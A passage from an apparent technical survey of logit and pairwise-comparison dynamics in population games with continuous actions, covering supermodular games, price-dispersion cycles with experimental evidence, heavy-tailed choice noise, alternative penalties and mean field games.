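U(y, μ) − U(x, μ) ≤ U(y, ν) − U(x, ν)

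whenever x < y. A move to a higher action thus becomes more attractive when others take higher actions.

The main example of Lahkar and colleagues has the payoff

U(x, μ) = m(x)a(μ) − c(x),

where a(μ) is the mean action in the population, m is now an increasing function of the player's own action, and c is an arbitrary cost. The gain from moving from x to y is (m(y) − m(x))a(μ) − (c(y) − c(x)), which increases with a(μ). The coordination and messaging games are special cases with m(x) = x. They have potentials, but the game has none if m is curved, because a player at x then affects a player at y differently from the reverse. Nor is it usually negative semidefinite, so neither of the earlier convergence theorems applies.

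For example, suppose people choose how much to contribute to an online forum, and a contribution of x earns x²(a(μ) − 1/2). The benefit grows with the square of the contribution, as it might if regular contributors gain a reputation. At η = 0.05 the game has three logit equilibria, with mean contributions of 0.252, 0.5 and 0.931. The average payoff is about −0.02 in the lowest and 0.38 in the highest, so the population can get stuck in an equilibrium where everybody is worse off.

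### Convergence by finite approximation

For finitely many actions, Hofbauer and Sandholm showed that the logit dynamic in supermodular games is strongly monotone. Roughly, if one population starts with higher actions than another, it stays strictly ahead. Such systems tend strongly to settle down. Lahkar and colleagues extend this result to a continuum of actions using the grid.

The paper first shows that a game with weakly continuous payoffs is supermodular exactly when all its grid versions are. It also requires the grid games to be irreducible, meaning that for any two neighbouring actions and any state, some small upward move by other players strictly increases the advantage of the higher action. The payoff m(x)a(μ) − c(x) meets this condition if m is strictly increasing.

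For a fixed grid, Hofbauer and Sandholm's theorem on large populations implies that the random process approaches the logit equilibria of the grid game. Smoothing one of these equilibria gives an equilibrium of the step-wise game. As the grid gets finer, a subsequence of these smoothed equilibria converges in total variation to a logit equilibrium of the original game. The step-wise dynamic is close to both the random process and the continuum logit dynamic, so Lahkar and colleagues conclude that the logit dynamic comes close to the set of logit equilibria.

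They call this medium-run convergence. For any ε > 0, there is a time after which a sufficiently large population is within ε of the logit equilibria, and it very probably stays there until any later date T fixed in advance. The medium run is long enough for the population to settle but too short for the rare jumps between equilibria that the messaging game illustrates.

The proof in the working paper has a gap. The number of cells needed for a good approximation depends on T, and the time the population needs to settle may depend on the number of cells. The proof doesn't bound this settling time as the grid gets finer, so there may be no grid on which the population both settles before T and tracks the continuum until T. Also, the general theory of strongly monotone systems guarantees convergence only from almost all initial states. In finitely many dimensions the exceptions have volume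 zero, but there is no equally natural notion of volume for states over a continuum.

### Direct arguments on the continuum

For the payoff m(x)a(μ) − c(x), the argument used for the contest over a resource avoids these problems, provided that m and c are bounded. The logit choice again depends on the population only through its mean a. If A(a) is the mean of that choice, then

da/dt = A(a) − a.

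The solution a of this single equation is monotone in time and stays between 0 and 1, so it converges, and the population then converges in total variation. This holds from every initial state, whether or not m is increasing. Complementarity determines how many equilibria there can be. The slope of A is the covariance of x and m(x) under the logit density, divided by η, and there can be several equilibria only if this slope exceeds 1 somewhere. In the forum example, the slope is 1.67 at the middle equilibrium, so a mean just above 0.5 rises to 0.931 and one just below falls to 0.252. At η = 0.2, the slope is below 1 everywhere and only the middle equilibrium remains.

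In general supermodular games, the order between states allows a partial result without a grid. If μ ≼ ν, the ratio of the logit density at ν to the logit density at μ is proportional to

exp((U(x, ν) − U(x, μ))/η),

which does not fall as x rises. The logit choice at ν therefore puts more players on higher actions, so L(μ) ≼ L(ν). The integrated form of the logit dynamic only averages such choices, and it follows that two solutions that start in order remain in order.

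Suppose everyone starts at 0. No state is lower, so the population at any time h > 0 is at least as high as at time 0. Because solutions stay in order, the population at time t + h is also at least as high as at time t. The population therefore never moves down, and it converges weakly. If payoffs are bounded, Lipschitz in total variation and weakly continuous, the limit is the lowest logit equilibrium, and convergence is in total variation. In the same way, a population that starts at 1 falls to the highest logit equilibrium.

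Every other solution lies between these two at all times. If the lowest and highest equilibria coincide, every population converges to the only logit equilibrium. If they differ, the argument shows only that the population ends up between them. The argument does not require linear payoffs, irreducibility or a finite horizon. A population that starts below its own logit choice, in the sense of ≼, also keeps rising and converges, though possibly not to the highest equilibrium.

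The order argument does not extend to pairwise updating. Suppose payoffs do not depend on the state and have a sharp peak at 0.5. With little noise, a player at 0.5 hardly ever moves, while a player at 0.4 accepts about half of the candidates and often jumps above 0.6. A population that starts at 0.4 therefore soon has more players above 0.6 than one that starts at 0.5, so the two are no longer in order. For the payoff x a(μ) − c(x) with a Lipschitz cost, the game has a potential and the earlier proof of convergence for pairwise updating applies. For supermodular games without a potential, such as the forum, proving that the pairwise logit dynamic converges at low noise needs another argument.

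## Games in which the population may cycle

The price market does not belong to any of the classes of games in which the logit dynamic provably converges at low noise. It has no potential, is not supermodular, and reverses the condition that defines negative semidefinite games. Burdett and Judd (1983) introduced the underlying model in *Equilibrium Price Dispersion* to show that identical, rational sellers may charge different prices for the same good.

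In the version that Lahkar and Riedel use, a share q₁ of buyers sees one price and the remaining share q₂ sees two. Let F(x) be the share of sellers who charge x or less. If no two sellers charge the same price, a seller at x earns

U(x, μ) = x(q₁ + 2q₂(1 − F(x))).

With one buyer per seller, on average q₁ buyers see only this seller's price x, and 2q₂ see it and one other. Each buyer who sees two prices buys from this seller if the other price is higher, which has probability 1 − F(x).

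In the only Nash equilibrium, every seller earns q₁. This is the profit of a seller at price 1, who sells only to buyers who see no other price. With q₁ = 1/2, solving x(3/2 − F(x)) = 1/2 gives the earlier distribution, F(x) = 3/2 − 1/(2x) for prices from 1/3 to 1. Half of the sellers charge less than 0.5, and the mean price is 0.55. A seller who charged less than 1/3 would earn less than 1/2 even after selling to every buyer who saw the price. In general, the lowest price is q₁/(2 − q₁).

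### Why joint price changes reinforce themselves

Suppose that q₂ = 1/2 and 10 per cent of sellers raise their price from 0.5 to 0.9. A seller at 0.5 then has fewer rivals at the same price, and a seller at 0.9 has fewer cheaper rivals. Each serves 0.05 more buyers on average, which raises profit by 0.025 at the lower price and 0.045 at the higher one. If the same sellers instead cut their price from 0.9 to 0.5, a seller at either price serves 0.05 fewer buyers on average, and a seller at 0.9 loses more profit. In both cases, the price the sellers move to becomes more profitable relative to the price they left.

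For two general states μ and ν, let Z(x) be the difference between their distribution functions. Without ties, U(x, μ) − U(x, ν) = −2q₂xZ(x), and integration by parts gives

∫ (U(x, μ) − U(x, ν)) (μ − ν)(dx) = −q₂ ∫ x d(Z²) = q₂ ∫ Z(x)² dx.

Lahkar and Riedel show that the result also holds with ties. The integral is positive whenever the states differ, so the game is positive definite. The corresponding integral was zero in the ticket line because one place in the line was worth the same to everybody, whereas here a buyer is worth more to a seller with a higher price.

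This sign undermines the Lyapunov argument. The function G, which measures what a player would gain by switching to the logit choice, now changes at the rate

dG/dt = q₂ ∫ Z(x)² dx − η (D(ℓ‖p) + D(p‖ℓ)),

where Z is the difference between the distribution functions of the logit choice and the current state. The first term pushes G up and the second pushes it down. Lahkar and Riedel conclude that the balance depends on η and that G gives no verdict.

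Because |Z| is at most half the total variation distance between the two distributions, Pinsker's inequality implies that the first term is at most q₂/(4η) times the size of the second. If the noise level η exceeds q₂/4, G therefore falls exponentially and the population converges. For q₂ = 1/2 the condition is η > 1/8, much weaker than the η > 4 that the general contraction argument requires with K = 4. At lower noise G may rise, but this alone would not prove instability.

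### Cycles with finitely many prices

Lahkar (2011), in *The dynamic instability of dispersed price equilibria*, replaced the interval with a finite list of prices. He proved that the equilibria with dispersed prices are unstable under the logit dynamic and related dynamics when noise is low. The reason is visible in the equation for a small deviation z from a logit equilibrium,

dz/dt = (1/η)QBz − z.

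The matrix B describes how the deviation changes payoffs, and the symmetric matrix Q describes how choices respond. An eigenvalue is the growth rate of a deviation that keeps its shape. If it is a complex number, the deviation oscillates and the real part gives its growth rate. In a positive definite game, all eigenvalues of QB have positive real parts for deviations that sum to zero. When η is small enough, these real parts divided by η outweigh the term −z, and the deviation grows.

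In Lahkar's simulations, the population then approached a limit cycle, a path that repeats itself after a fixed time. Sellers undercut one another until prices are so low that charging the maximum to the uninformed buyers pays better. Many then jump to high prices, and the undercutting starts again. The cycles persisted when sellers could choose among 100 prices, and they hardly changed as the grid of prices became finer. In one simple case, Lahkar proved that a limit cycle exists.

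### The conjecture for a continuum of prices

To extend this result towards the continuum, Lahkar and Riedel use their proof that the dynamics on a fine grid stay close to those on the continuum over any fixed period. They measure the distance between two states by the largest difference between the states' distribution functions (the Kolmogorov distance). Apart from ties, payoffs depend on the state only through its distribution function F, so the logit choice is Lipschitz in this distance.

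Lahkar and Riedel therefore conjectured that the logit equilibrium is also unstable on the continuum, and that nearby populations approach a limit cycle. The approximation does not prove this, because it holds only over a finite time. The instability might weaken as the grid gets finer and disappear in the limit. They thought this unlikely because the simulated cycles changed so little, but stability on a grid can differ from stability on the continuum, as the earlier game of matching a target showed.

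Proving the conjecture directly would require finding the eigenvalues for the continuous action space, but Lahkar and Riedel knew of no suitable spectral theory for equations on measures. Lahkar and colleagues later developed a general theory, but they proved convergence only in potential and negative semidefinite games. The conjecture still seems to have no published proof.

### Finding the eigenvalues

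For this payoff, one can find the eigenvalues by hand. The calculation below starts from the logit dynamic and does not come from the literature. Let p* be the density of the logit equilibrium, and let φ(x) be a small deviation in the distribution function that grows like exp(λt). It changes payoffs by −2q₂xφ(x), so the logit rule gives

(1 + λ)φ′(x) = p*(x)(c − 2q₂xφ(x))/η,

where the constant c keeps the total share of sellers at 1. The deviation must be zero at both ends of the interval. Solving the equation from φ(0) = 0 shows that φ(1) = 0 holds only if

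∫ p*(x) exp(κA(x)) dx = 0,

with κ = 2q₂/(η(1 + λ)) and A(x) = ∫₀ˣ y p*(y) dy.

As η goes to zero, the logit equilibrium approaches the Nash equilibrium, and for the Nash density the integral has a closed form. Its roots give

λ ≈ q₁/(η(1 + 2πin/log r)) − 1, for n = ±1, ±2, …,

where q₁ is also the equilibrium profit and r = (2 − q₁)/q₁ is the ratio of the highest to the lowest price. The largest real part belongs to n = ±1:

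q₁/(η(1 + (2π/log r)²)) − 1.

For every q₁ between 0 and 1, this is positive when η is small enough. With q₁ = 1/2 it equals 0.0148/η − 1, so the equilibrium loses stability when the noise level η falls below 0.0148, or about 3 per cent of profit. Allowing for the difference between the logit and Nash equilibria lowers the threshold to about 0.014. At η = 0.005, a small deviation circles the equilibrium once every 0.37 units of time and roughly doubles on each circuit.

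Instability follows from the eigenvalues by a standard theorem on differential equations in Banach spaces, which applies because the logit map is smooth in total variation and its linear approximation is a compact operator. The logit equilibrium is therefore unstable at low noise, as Lahkar and Riedel conjectured.

It is also the only logit equilibrium. Any other would have a distribution function that solves

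F′(x) = C exp(x(q₁ + 2q₂(1 − F(x)))/η), F(0) = 0,

for some constant C. A larger C gives a larger F at every x > 0, so only one value of C gives F(1) = 1. A population that does not converge to this equilibrium therefore cannot settle anywhere else. The eigenvalues are never real and positive, because the integral above is positive for real κ, so the instability begins as a growing oscillation. Whether the oscillation ends in a limit cycle on the continuum is still open, since the calculation covers only small deviations.

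### Would pairwise updating stop the cycle?

The pairwise logit dynamic of Yoshioka and Tsujimura has the same unique rest point, but no published work seems to examine its stability in this market. A similar calculation shows that pairwise updating does not remove the instability, at least for q₁ = 1/2. A small deviation now follows

dz/dt = (1/η)KBz − Rz,

where R describes the return to equilibrium at fixed payoffs and stays bounded as noise falls. The operator K is symmetric and nonnegative because flows balance pair by pair at equilibrium. Since the game is positive definite, every nonzero eigenvalue of KB has a positive real part.

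On a continuum, however, all the eigenvalues could be zero. A nonzero sum of their squares would rule this out. In the low-noise limit, the weight on the flow between prices x and y is 1/(2(x² + y²)), and numerical integration gives a sum of about −0.002, so at least one eigenvalue is not zero. Dividing that eigenvalue by a small enough η makes it outweigh R. The noise threshold and the size of any cycle may still differ from those of the logit dynamic.

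### Sellers who adjust gradually

Cycles are less likely to persist when players must change their actions gradually. In the gradient dynamics of *Evolutionary Dynamics over Continuous Action Spaces for Population Games* (Friedman and Ostrov, 2012), each player moves towards higher payoffs at a speed equal to the slope of the payoff. Rabanal and Lee (2017) solved the resulting equation numerically for the Burdett–Judd model in *On the dynamic stability of a price dispersion model using gradient dynamics*. Prices settled at a stationary distribution instead of cycling, but that distribution was not a Nash equilibrium.

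Sellers can get stuck in this way when, for example, q₁ = 1/2, 10 per cent of sellers charge exactly 1, and the others spread their prices from 0.4 to 1 so that each seller below 1 earns 0.6. The sellers at 1 earn only 0.55. Any of them could gain almost 0.05 by charging slightly less, but the payoff jumps at 1 and its slope just below 1 is zero, so sellers who follow only the slope do not change their prices.

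### Price cycles in the laboratory

In *The dynamics of price dispersion, or Edgeworth variations*, Cason, Friedman and Wagener (2005) found a significant cycle in laboratory prices. An unusually crowded band of prices drifted down to the bottom of the equilibrium range and then jumped up. A mixture of gradient and logit dynamics seemed to reproduce the data best. The sellers all set prices simultaneously, and a typical 30-period run contained only one or two full cycles.

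In *An Experimental Investigation of Price Dispersion and Cycles*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2021) let groups of six sellers change prices at any time, with computers playing the buyers. They compared a market that theory predicts to be unstable with one it predicts to be stable. In the stable market, some buyers see three prices. When rivals change their prices, a low-priced seller therefore gains or loses more buyers than a high-priced one, which can offset the smaller amount it earns from each buyer. *The Stability of Price Dispersion under Seller and Consumer Learning* (Hopkins and Seymour, 2002) gives the exact stability condition.

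For the unstable market, Cason and colleagues calculated numerically that the logit equilibrium loses stability when 1/η exceeds about 0.69. Equilibrium profit in this market is 120 and the highest price is twice the lowest, so the formula above gives the same threshold.

The table shows results for sellers who could change prices almost instantly and saw both their rivals' prices and the profit available at every price.

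| | Unstable market | Stable market |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who see one, two and three prices | 67%, 33%, 0% | 80%, 10%, 10% |
| Median price in Nash equilibrium | 1.20 | 1.48 |
| Observed median price | 1.32 | 1.48 |
| Cycle crossings per period in the predicted direction | 8.3 | 9.5 |
| Crossings in the opposite direction | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Average size of the cycle | 0.145 | 0.087 |

To detect cycles, Cason and colleagues plotted the median price against the spread between the 25th and 75th percentiles. They counted how often the market crossed a fixed line in each direction, and measured the cycle's size by the distance from its centre at these crossings. Cycles were larger in the unstable market, as predicted. They also persisted in the stable market with no sign of fading within a trading period, contrary to the prediction for an infinite population. With only six sellers, individual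 price changes may keep restarting oscillations that would otherwise die out.

Business professionals produced much the same pattern as students. So did sellers who saw no rival prices, although their cycles were less regular. Sellers were slower to cut prices than to raise them. They left their price unchanged 53 per cent of the time when the best response was lower, and 43 per cent of the time when it was higher. A small cut usually reduces profit unless it undercuts the next rival, so a seller who looks only at small changes has little reason to start cutting. This may help explain why the median price in the unstable market stayed above its equilibrium value.

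## Other noise distributions

So far, players respond to payoffs exponentially. If noise takes the form of random shocks to payoffs, this response follows from shocks ε with a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a shock below z is exp(−e^(−z)). An action with payoff U then has a total U + ηε below t with probability

exp(−e^(U/η) e^(−t/η)).

Whenever this probability has the form exp(−wh(t)), with the same function h for every action, an action's chance of having the highest total is proportional to its weight w. Here w = exp(U/η).

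On a fine grid of actions, only the upper tail of the shock distribution matters, because the highest of very many perturbed payoffs comes from an exceptionally large shock. The probability that a Gumbel shock exceeds z falls like e^(−z), and other distributions with such a tail give the same choice density. If shocks with a much heavier tail, falling like z^(−a), are added to payoffs, the largest shock is far larger than any difference in payoffs, and choice becomes uniform as the grid gets finer. If these shocks multiply payoffs instead, an action with payoff U > 0 has a perturbed payoff above a high level t with probability proportional to U^a, so the choice density is also proportional to U^a.

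### The κ-exponential and the q-exponential

The κ-exponential behaves like the exponential for small arguments and like a power for large ones. Yoshioka, Tsujimura and Yoshioka (2024), in *A rational logit dynamic for decision-making under uncertainty*, define it as

e_κ(z) = (κz + √(1 + κ²z²))^(1/κ)

for κ between 0 and 1, with e₀(z) = exp(z). It can also be written as

e_κ(z) = exp(arcsinh(κz)/κ),

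where arcsinh(z) = log(z + √(1 + z²)) is nearly linear around zero and grows like a logarithm further out. For large z, e_κ(z) is therefore close to (2κz)^(1/κ). At z = 10 the function equals 22,026 for κ = 0, 102 for κ = 0.5 and 20 for κ = 1. Since arcsinh(−z) = −arcsinh(z), it also satisfies e_κ(z)e_κ(−z) = 1, like the exponential.

The q-exponential is better known:

(1 + (1 − q)z)^(1/(1−q)).

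For q = 1 − κ, the q-exponential grows with the same power, 1/κ, but lacks that symmetry. If q is below 1, the expression in brackets becomes negative for very negative z, and the usual convention sets the function to zero there, so players never choose actions with very low payoffs. If q is above 1, the function becomes infinite at z = 1/(q − 1). Yoshioka (2024), in *Computational analysis on a linkage between generalized logit dynamic and discounted mean field game*, describes choice as more sensitive than in the exponential case for q < 1 and less sensitive for q > 1. This is true for negative z, but the reverse is true for positive z.

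### The rational logit dynamic

The rational logit dynamic differs from the logit dynamic only in its choice density, which is proportional to e_κ(U(x, μ)/η). Yoshioka and colleagues prove that it has exactly one solution from every initial state if payoffs are bounded and Lipschitz. This follows quickly from the formula with arcsinh, because a rational logit player behaves like an ordinary logit player with noise level 1 and payoffs arcsinh(κU/η)/κ. This transformation multiplies payoff differences by at most 1/η, so the earlier bound K/η on the response to a change in the state still holds.

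The convergence theorems do not extend so easily. In the transformed game, a player's effect on the payoff of action x also depends on how high that payoff already is, so a potential game or a negative semidefinite game will usually lose its defining property.

When noise is small and payoffs are positive, e_κ(U/η) is close to (2κ/η)^(1/κ) U^(1/κ). The first factor is the same for all actions and cancels when the weights are divided by their total. The choice density therefore tends to one proportional to

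U(x, μ)^(1/κ),

and players do not approach the best response. If all payoffs exceed some positive constant, Yoshioka and colleagues prove that solutions converge in total variation, over any fixed period, to those of the equation with this limiting density. They bound the error by a multiple of η. Expanding the square root gives a multiple of η², which fits one of their simulations, where the error at time 10 fell from 0.0024 to 0.000024 when they cut the noise from 0.001 to 0.0001.

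Suppose U(x) = 1 + x, whatever the others do. The best action is 1, and the table shows the mean action at the rest point.

| | η = 1 | η = 0.1 | η = 0.01 | Limit as η → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0 (ordinary logit) | 0.582 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 1 |
| κ = 0.1 | 0.581 | 0.811 | 0.834 | 0.834 |
| κ = 0.5 | 0.566 | 0.606 | 0.607 | 0.607 |
| κ = 1 | 0.546 | 0.555 | 0.556 | 0.556 |

At κ = 1 the limiting density is (1 + x)/1.5, so the best action has only twice the density of the worst. Reducing η below 0.1 has almost no effect, and κ determines how precisely players choose.

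These numbers depend on where payoffs are zero. Adding a constant to every payoff doesn't affect an ordinary logit player, but if every payoff in the example is 100 higher, the limiting density is proportional to 101 + x, which is almost uniform. If every payoff is 2 lower, the best action earns 0 and the rest earn less. The population then converges to the best action as noise vanishes, for every κ up to 1. At κ = 1 it converges slowly, with an average shortfall of 0.17 at η = 0.01. An economist who fits this model therefore has to decide what a payoff of zero means, for example whether a fisher's payoff includes the value of a day off.

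Yoshioka's version with the q-exponential removes this dependence by using payoff differences. It computes the choice weights relative to each reference action and then sums them over all reference actions. For q ≠ 1, however, the existence proof requires η to exceed 2|1 − q| times the bound on payoffs, so it does not cover the small-noise limit.

### Effects on equilibrium

In the contest over a resource with κ = 1 and vanishing noise, the choice density is proportional to the payoff. Mean aggression then settles at 0.38 instead of the Nash value of 0.25. The average payoff is 0.21, compared with 0.375 in a Nash equilibrium, because players keep choosing aggressive actions that earn little.

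Heavier tails can also reduce the number of equilibria. Adding 1 to every payoff in the coordination game gives U(x, μ) = 1 + x(m − 1/2). Ordinary logit still has three equilibria when η is below 1/12. With κ = 1, the mean of new choices rises at most half as fast as m, so the population converges to the uniform distribution from every initial state, even at very low noise. Payoffs are all around 1, and differences of a few per cent hardly affect a player whose errors grow in proportion to payoffs.

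Yoshioka (2023), in *Non-singularity of the generalized logit dynamic with an application to fishing tourism*, studies the q-exponential with q > 1 and negative payoffs. The limiting density is then proportional to |U|^(−1/(q−1)). In his model of fishing around Mount Hakusan in Japan, x is how often a visitor fishes, and

U(x, μ) = −1/(x(1 − x)) − ∫ exp(−(x − y)) μ(dy).

The first term penalizes fishing very rarely or very often, and the second penalizes fishing less than others do. In the pure Nash equilibrium, everyone chooses 0.531. Under ordinary logit, the simulated population gathers there as noise falls, but with q = 1.2 it stays spread out, and the limiting density at x = 0.2 is about 12 per cent of its peak. Yoshioka left open whether the peak is exactly at the Nash action. It is at the best response to the spread-out population, which is close to the Nash action here but need not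 equal it.

### Heavier tails in pairwise comparison

Yoshioka and Tsujimura's generalized pairwise logit dynamic uses the κ-exponential in the acceptance probability:

a(x, y, μ) = 1 / (1 + e_κ((U(x, μ) − U(y, μ))/η)).

Because e_κ(z)e_κ(−z) = 1, the chance of accepting y at x and the chance of accepting x at y still add up to 1. Only payoff differences matter, so adding a constant to every payoff has no effect. A larger κ makes serious mistakes more likely. At η = 0.01, a player accepts a candidate whose payoff is 0.5 lower with probability about 2 × 10⁻²² for κ = 0, 0.0004 for κ = 0.5 and 0.01 for κ = 1.

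The dynamic changes continuously with κ. Near κ = 0, this is because arcsinh(κz)/κ differs from z by at most κ²|z|³/6, so the acceptance probability changes by at most κ²|z|³/24. With bounded payoffs and fixed noise, solutions at a fixed time therefore differ from those of the pairwise logit dynamic by order κ², though their long-run behaviour may differ more.

For any positive κ, the flows no longer balance between every pair of actions. The ratio a(x, y, μ)/a(y, x, μ) is e_κ((U(y, μ) − U(x, μ))/η), so flows between x and y cancel only if the density at y equals this ratio times the density at x. With κ = 1 and three actions whose payoffs are 0, η and 2η, balance between neighbouring payoffs requires the density to rise by a factor of e₁(1) = 2.41 at each step, or 5.83 in total. But balance between the lowest and highest payoffs requires a factor of e₁(2) = 4.24, so no density satisfies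 both conditions. In general, only the exponential avoids this conflict.

Suppose that these are the only actions and that players consider each alternative once per unit of time on average. At the rest point, 12.8, 26.7 and 60.5 per cent of players use the low, middle and high action. Weights proportional to e₁(0), e₁(1) and e₁(2) would give 13.1, 31.6 and 55.4 per cent, so the rest point is not the rational logit choice. Players also continue to circulate at the rest point. Per unit of time, a net 1.2 per cent of the population moves from low to middle, and the same share moves from middle to high and from high directly to low. Players tend to move up one action at a time but drop directly from high to low, because heavy tails make large mistakes relatively common.

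The earlier proofs that pairwise updating converges in potential and negative semidefinite games rely on balanced flows, so they do not cover κ > 0. The argument for large noise still applies because e_κ(z) is at most exp(z) for positive z, so the smallest acceptance probability is at least as high as before, and the S-shaped curve is no steeper.

As η goes to zero, the probability of accepting a candidate action tends to 1 if it is better than the current one, 0 if it is worse and 1/2 if it is equally good. This limit is the same for every κ, unlike in the rational logit dynamic, where the weights of good and bad actions all grow with the same power of 1/η and dividing by their total leaves their ratios unchanged. In a pairwise comparison, the acceptance probability depends on the size of e_κ relative to the fixed number 1, so the probability of any given mistake goes to zero with η.

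With U(x) = 1 + x, the rest point of the pairwise dynamic therefore converges weakly to the point mass at 1 for every κ. A player at x raises the mean action at a rate of (1 − x)²/2 by accepting better candidates. At rest, mistakes must offset these gains, and since mistakes become rare, almost all players must be close to 1. But in the contest, κ can still affect which Nash equilibrium the population approaches. Payoff differences there shrink along with η, so their ratio to η stays finite and mistakes do not become rare.

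### Penalties other than entropy

Lahkar and colleagues generalize the effort version of logit choice. In their model, a player chooses a density g over actions to maximise the average payoff minus ηv(g), where v is a convex penalty that replaces minus the entropy. They call the resulting choice the generalized perturbed best response, and they call the rest points of its dynamic perturbed equilibria. Two other penalties lead to power-like densities.

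| Penalty | v(g) | Choice density |
|---|---|---|
| Tsallis, with 0 < γ < 1 | ∫ (g − g^γ)/(γ(1 − γ)) dx | [η/((1 − γ)(θ − U(x, μ)))]^(1/(1−γ)) |
| Burg | −∫ log g dx | η/(θ − U(x, μ)) |

The number θ lies above the highest payoff and makes the density integrate to 1. It usually has no closed form and changes with the population state, so a simulation has to solve for it at every step. This is easy to do numerically because the integral falls as θ rises. (The 2021 working paper has an extra γ in the Tsallis formula, which Mukherjee's thesis corrects.)

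Under the Tsallis penalty, θ falls to the highest payoff as noise vanishes, so players approach the best response even though their choice densities are also powers. For q = 2 − γ, the softmax rule in Yoshioka's Hakusan model gives a density proportional to the same power of θ − U, but with θ fixed at η/(q − 1). This θ tends to 0 as η does, so a gap remains between it and the highest payoff if that payoff is negative. Yoshioka concludes that the exponential is essential for approximating a Nash equilibrium. That is true of his game under a softmax rule with a fixed zero, but not of noisy choice in general. Lahkar and colleagues prove that limits of perturbed equilibria are Nash equilibria if moving a small share of players changes the penalty only a little, and they show that the Tsallis and Burg penalties meet their version of this condition.

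In the example U(x) = 1 + x with η = 0.1, players earn 0.1 less than the best payoff on average under both the Burg penalty and entropy. Under the Burg penalty, half of the players choose an action within 0.007 of the best one, compared with 0.069 under entropy. But large errors are more common under the Burg penalty, with 7 per cent of players choosing an action below 1/2, compared with 0.7 per cent under entropy.

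### Convergence with other penalties

Lahkar and colleagues prove that the population converges to the set of perturbed equilibria in potential games, and to a unique perturbed equilibrium in negative semidefinite games. Their theorems cover initial densities that have a bounded slope and lie between two positive constants. The proofs use the same two functions as the logit proofs, with −v in place of entropy.

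The main step requires only that the penalty be convex. Let G again be what a player would gain by switching from the population's current density to the optimal one, now with the general penalty. With payoffs held fixed, the penalized payoff is concave in the density, so moving the population towards the optimal density raises it at a rate of at least G. In a potential game, F − ηv therefore rises at a rate of at least G. In a negative semidefinite game, the change in payoffs does not increase G, so G shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t). The published theorem gives no rate, but this argument extends the earlier rate for G from entropy to the general penalty.

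The theorems require v to be strongly convex, which means that averaging two densities must reduce the penalty by at least a fixed multiple of the square of their total variation distance. The Tsallis and Burg penalties do not have this property on a continuum, although Lahkar and colleagues state that they do. For example, two populations might each have half of their players spread evenly over [0,1] and the other half in a very short interval, with no overlap between the two short intervals. The total variation distance between the populations is 1 however short the intervals are, but the reduction in the Burg penalty goes to zero with the intervals' length, and is only 0.0008 when that length is 0.0001. This cannot happen with finitely many actions, because no probability exceeds 1.

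The gap does not matter if payoffs are Lipschitz in the action. For a given η, all choice densities then stay below a common bound, and both penalties are strongly convex on the set of densities below that bound. For less regular payoffs, an optimal density may not exist. For example, with the payoff −√|x − 1/2|, the Burg penalty and η below 0.35, the density η/(θ − U) integrates to less than 1 even at the lowest possible θ. The player would want to put positive probability on exactly 1/2, which no density can do.

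The choice of penalty also matters when a game has many Nash equilibria. In the contest, entropy selects the density 3.70 exp(−3.59x) as noise vanishes. The Burg penalty selects

p(x) = 1/(0.10 + 3.59x),

which also has mean 1/4 but is 2.7 times as high at both ends of the interval. Mukherjee's thesis reports a similar pattern in simulations of Cournot competition, where firms choose quantities and the price falls with total output. With linear costs there is a continuum of Nash equilibria. Starting from the uniform distribution, the densities under the entropy, Tsallis and Burg penalties still differed clearly at η = 0.006, the lowest noise level in the simulations.

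## Forward-looking players and players who differ

Players in all the models so far respond only to current payoffs, and almost all of these models give every player in a population the same payoff function. Real anglers, for example, plan a whole season and differ in skill. Models of players who plan ahead are usually mean field games, in which each member of a very large population maximises earnings over time, given the population's expected path. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions helped develop the theory in the 2000s. Yoshioka and Tsujimura constructed a mean field game whose players follow the pairwise logit rule when their planning horizon shrinks to zero.

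### Two equations that run in opposite directions

The game lasts from time 0 to time T. A player at x chooses a rate a(y) of moving to each candidate y and pays a control cost c(a(y)), added up over all candidates. Let V(t, x) be the most that a player at x can expect to earn, net of these costs, between t and T. It satisfies

−∂V/∂t = U(x, μ(t)) + ∫ max_a [a(V(t, y) − V(t, x)) − c(a)] dy,

which is known as the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. As time passes, the player collects the current payoff and has chances to move to more valuable actions.

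Nothing remains to be earned at time T, so V(T, x) = 0, and one solves the equation for V backward from there. The population equation is the same as in the pairwise dynamic, but with the optimal rates in place of the logit acceptance probabilities, and one solves it forward from the initial state. The two equations must be solved together, because the values depend on the population's future path and that path depends on the values.

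### Acceptance probabilities from a control cost

At the best rate, a small increase in a costs as much as it gains, so c′(a) = V(t, y) − V(t, x). Yoshioka and Tsujimura work backward from the rule they want. If the rate is to be the logit probability 1/(1 + exp(−d/η)) for a value difference d, then c′(a) must equal η log(a/(1 − a)). Integrating, with c(1/2) = 0, gives

c(a) = η (a log a + (1 − a) log(1 − a) + log 2).

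This cost is η times the relative entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability a, compared with a fair coin. The same steps with the κ-exponential, a heavier-tailed version of the exponential, give explicit costs for two other values of κ.

| κ | Cost c(a)/η | a = 0.9 | a = 0.999 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a log a + (1 − a) log(1 − a) + log 2 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1 − 2√(a(1 − a)) | 0.40 | 0.94 | 1 |
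| 1 | −log(2√(a(1 − a))) | 0.51 | 2.76 | Infinite |

All three costs are symmetric around 1/2. The cost is zero for a player who accepts half of the candidates regardless of their value, and it is the same for refusing every candidate as for accepting every candidate. It therefore penalizes selectivity, and Yoshioka and Tsujimura interpret it as the cost of information. Large mistakes are more common at κ = 1 because avoiding them completely would incur an infinite cost.

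### Shrinking the planning horizon

Suppose now that a player looks ahead only for a short time h. The action held now can then earn only about h times its payoff, so value differences are tiny and the player accepts nearly half of all candidates. To prevent this, Yoshioka and Tsujimura multiply the payoff by 1/h. They approximate the average payoff over the window by the payoff at its end and expand to first order in h. The player then maximises

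∫ [a(y)(U(y, μ) − U(x, μ)) − c(a(y))] dy,

which has the same form as before, with current payoffs in place of values. The solution is the pairwise logit rule.

The paper presents this derivation as heuristic. It assumes that the controlled jump process exists and that the value function is smooth, and it does not derive the game from one with finitely many players. Using the payoff at the end of the window also leaves out a factor of 2. A player who commits to fixed rates for the whole window switches, on average, halfway through it, so gets only half the gain. The optimal rates are then those of the pairwise rule with noise level 2η.

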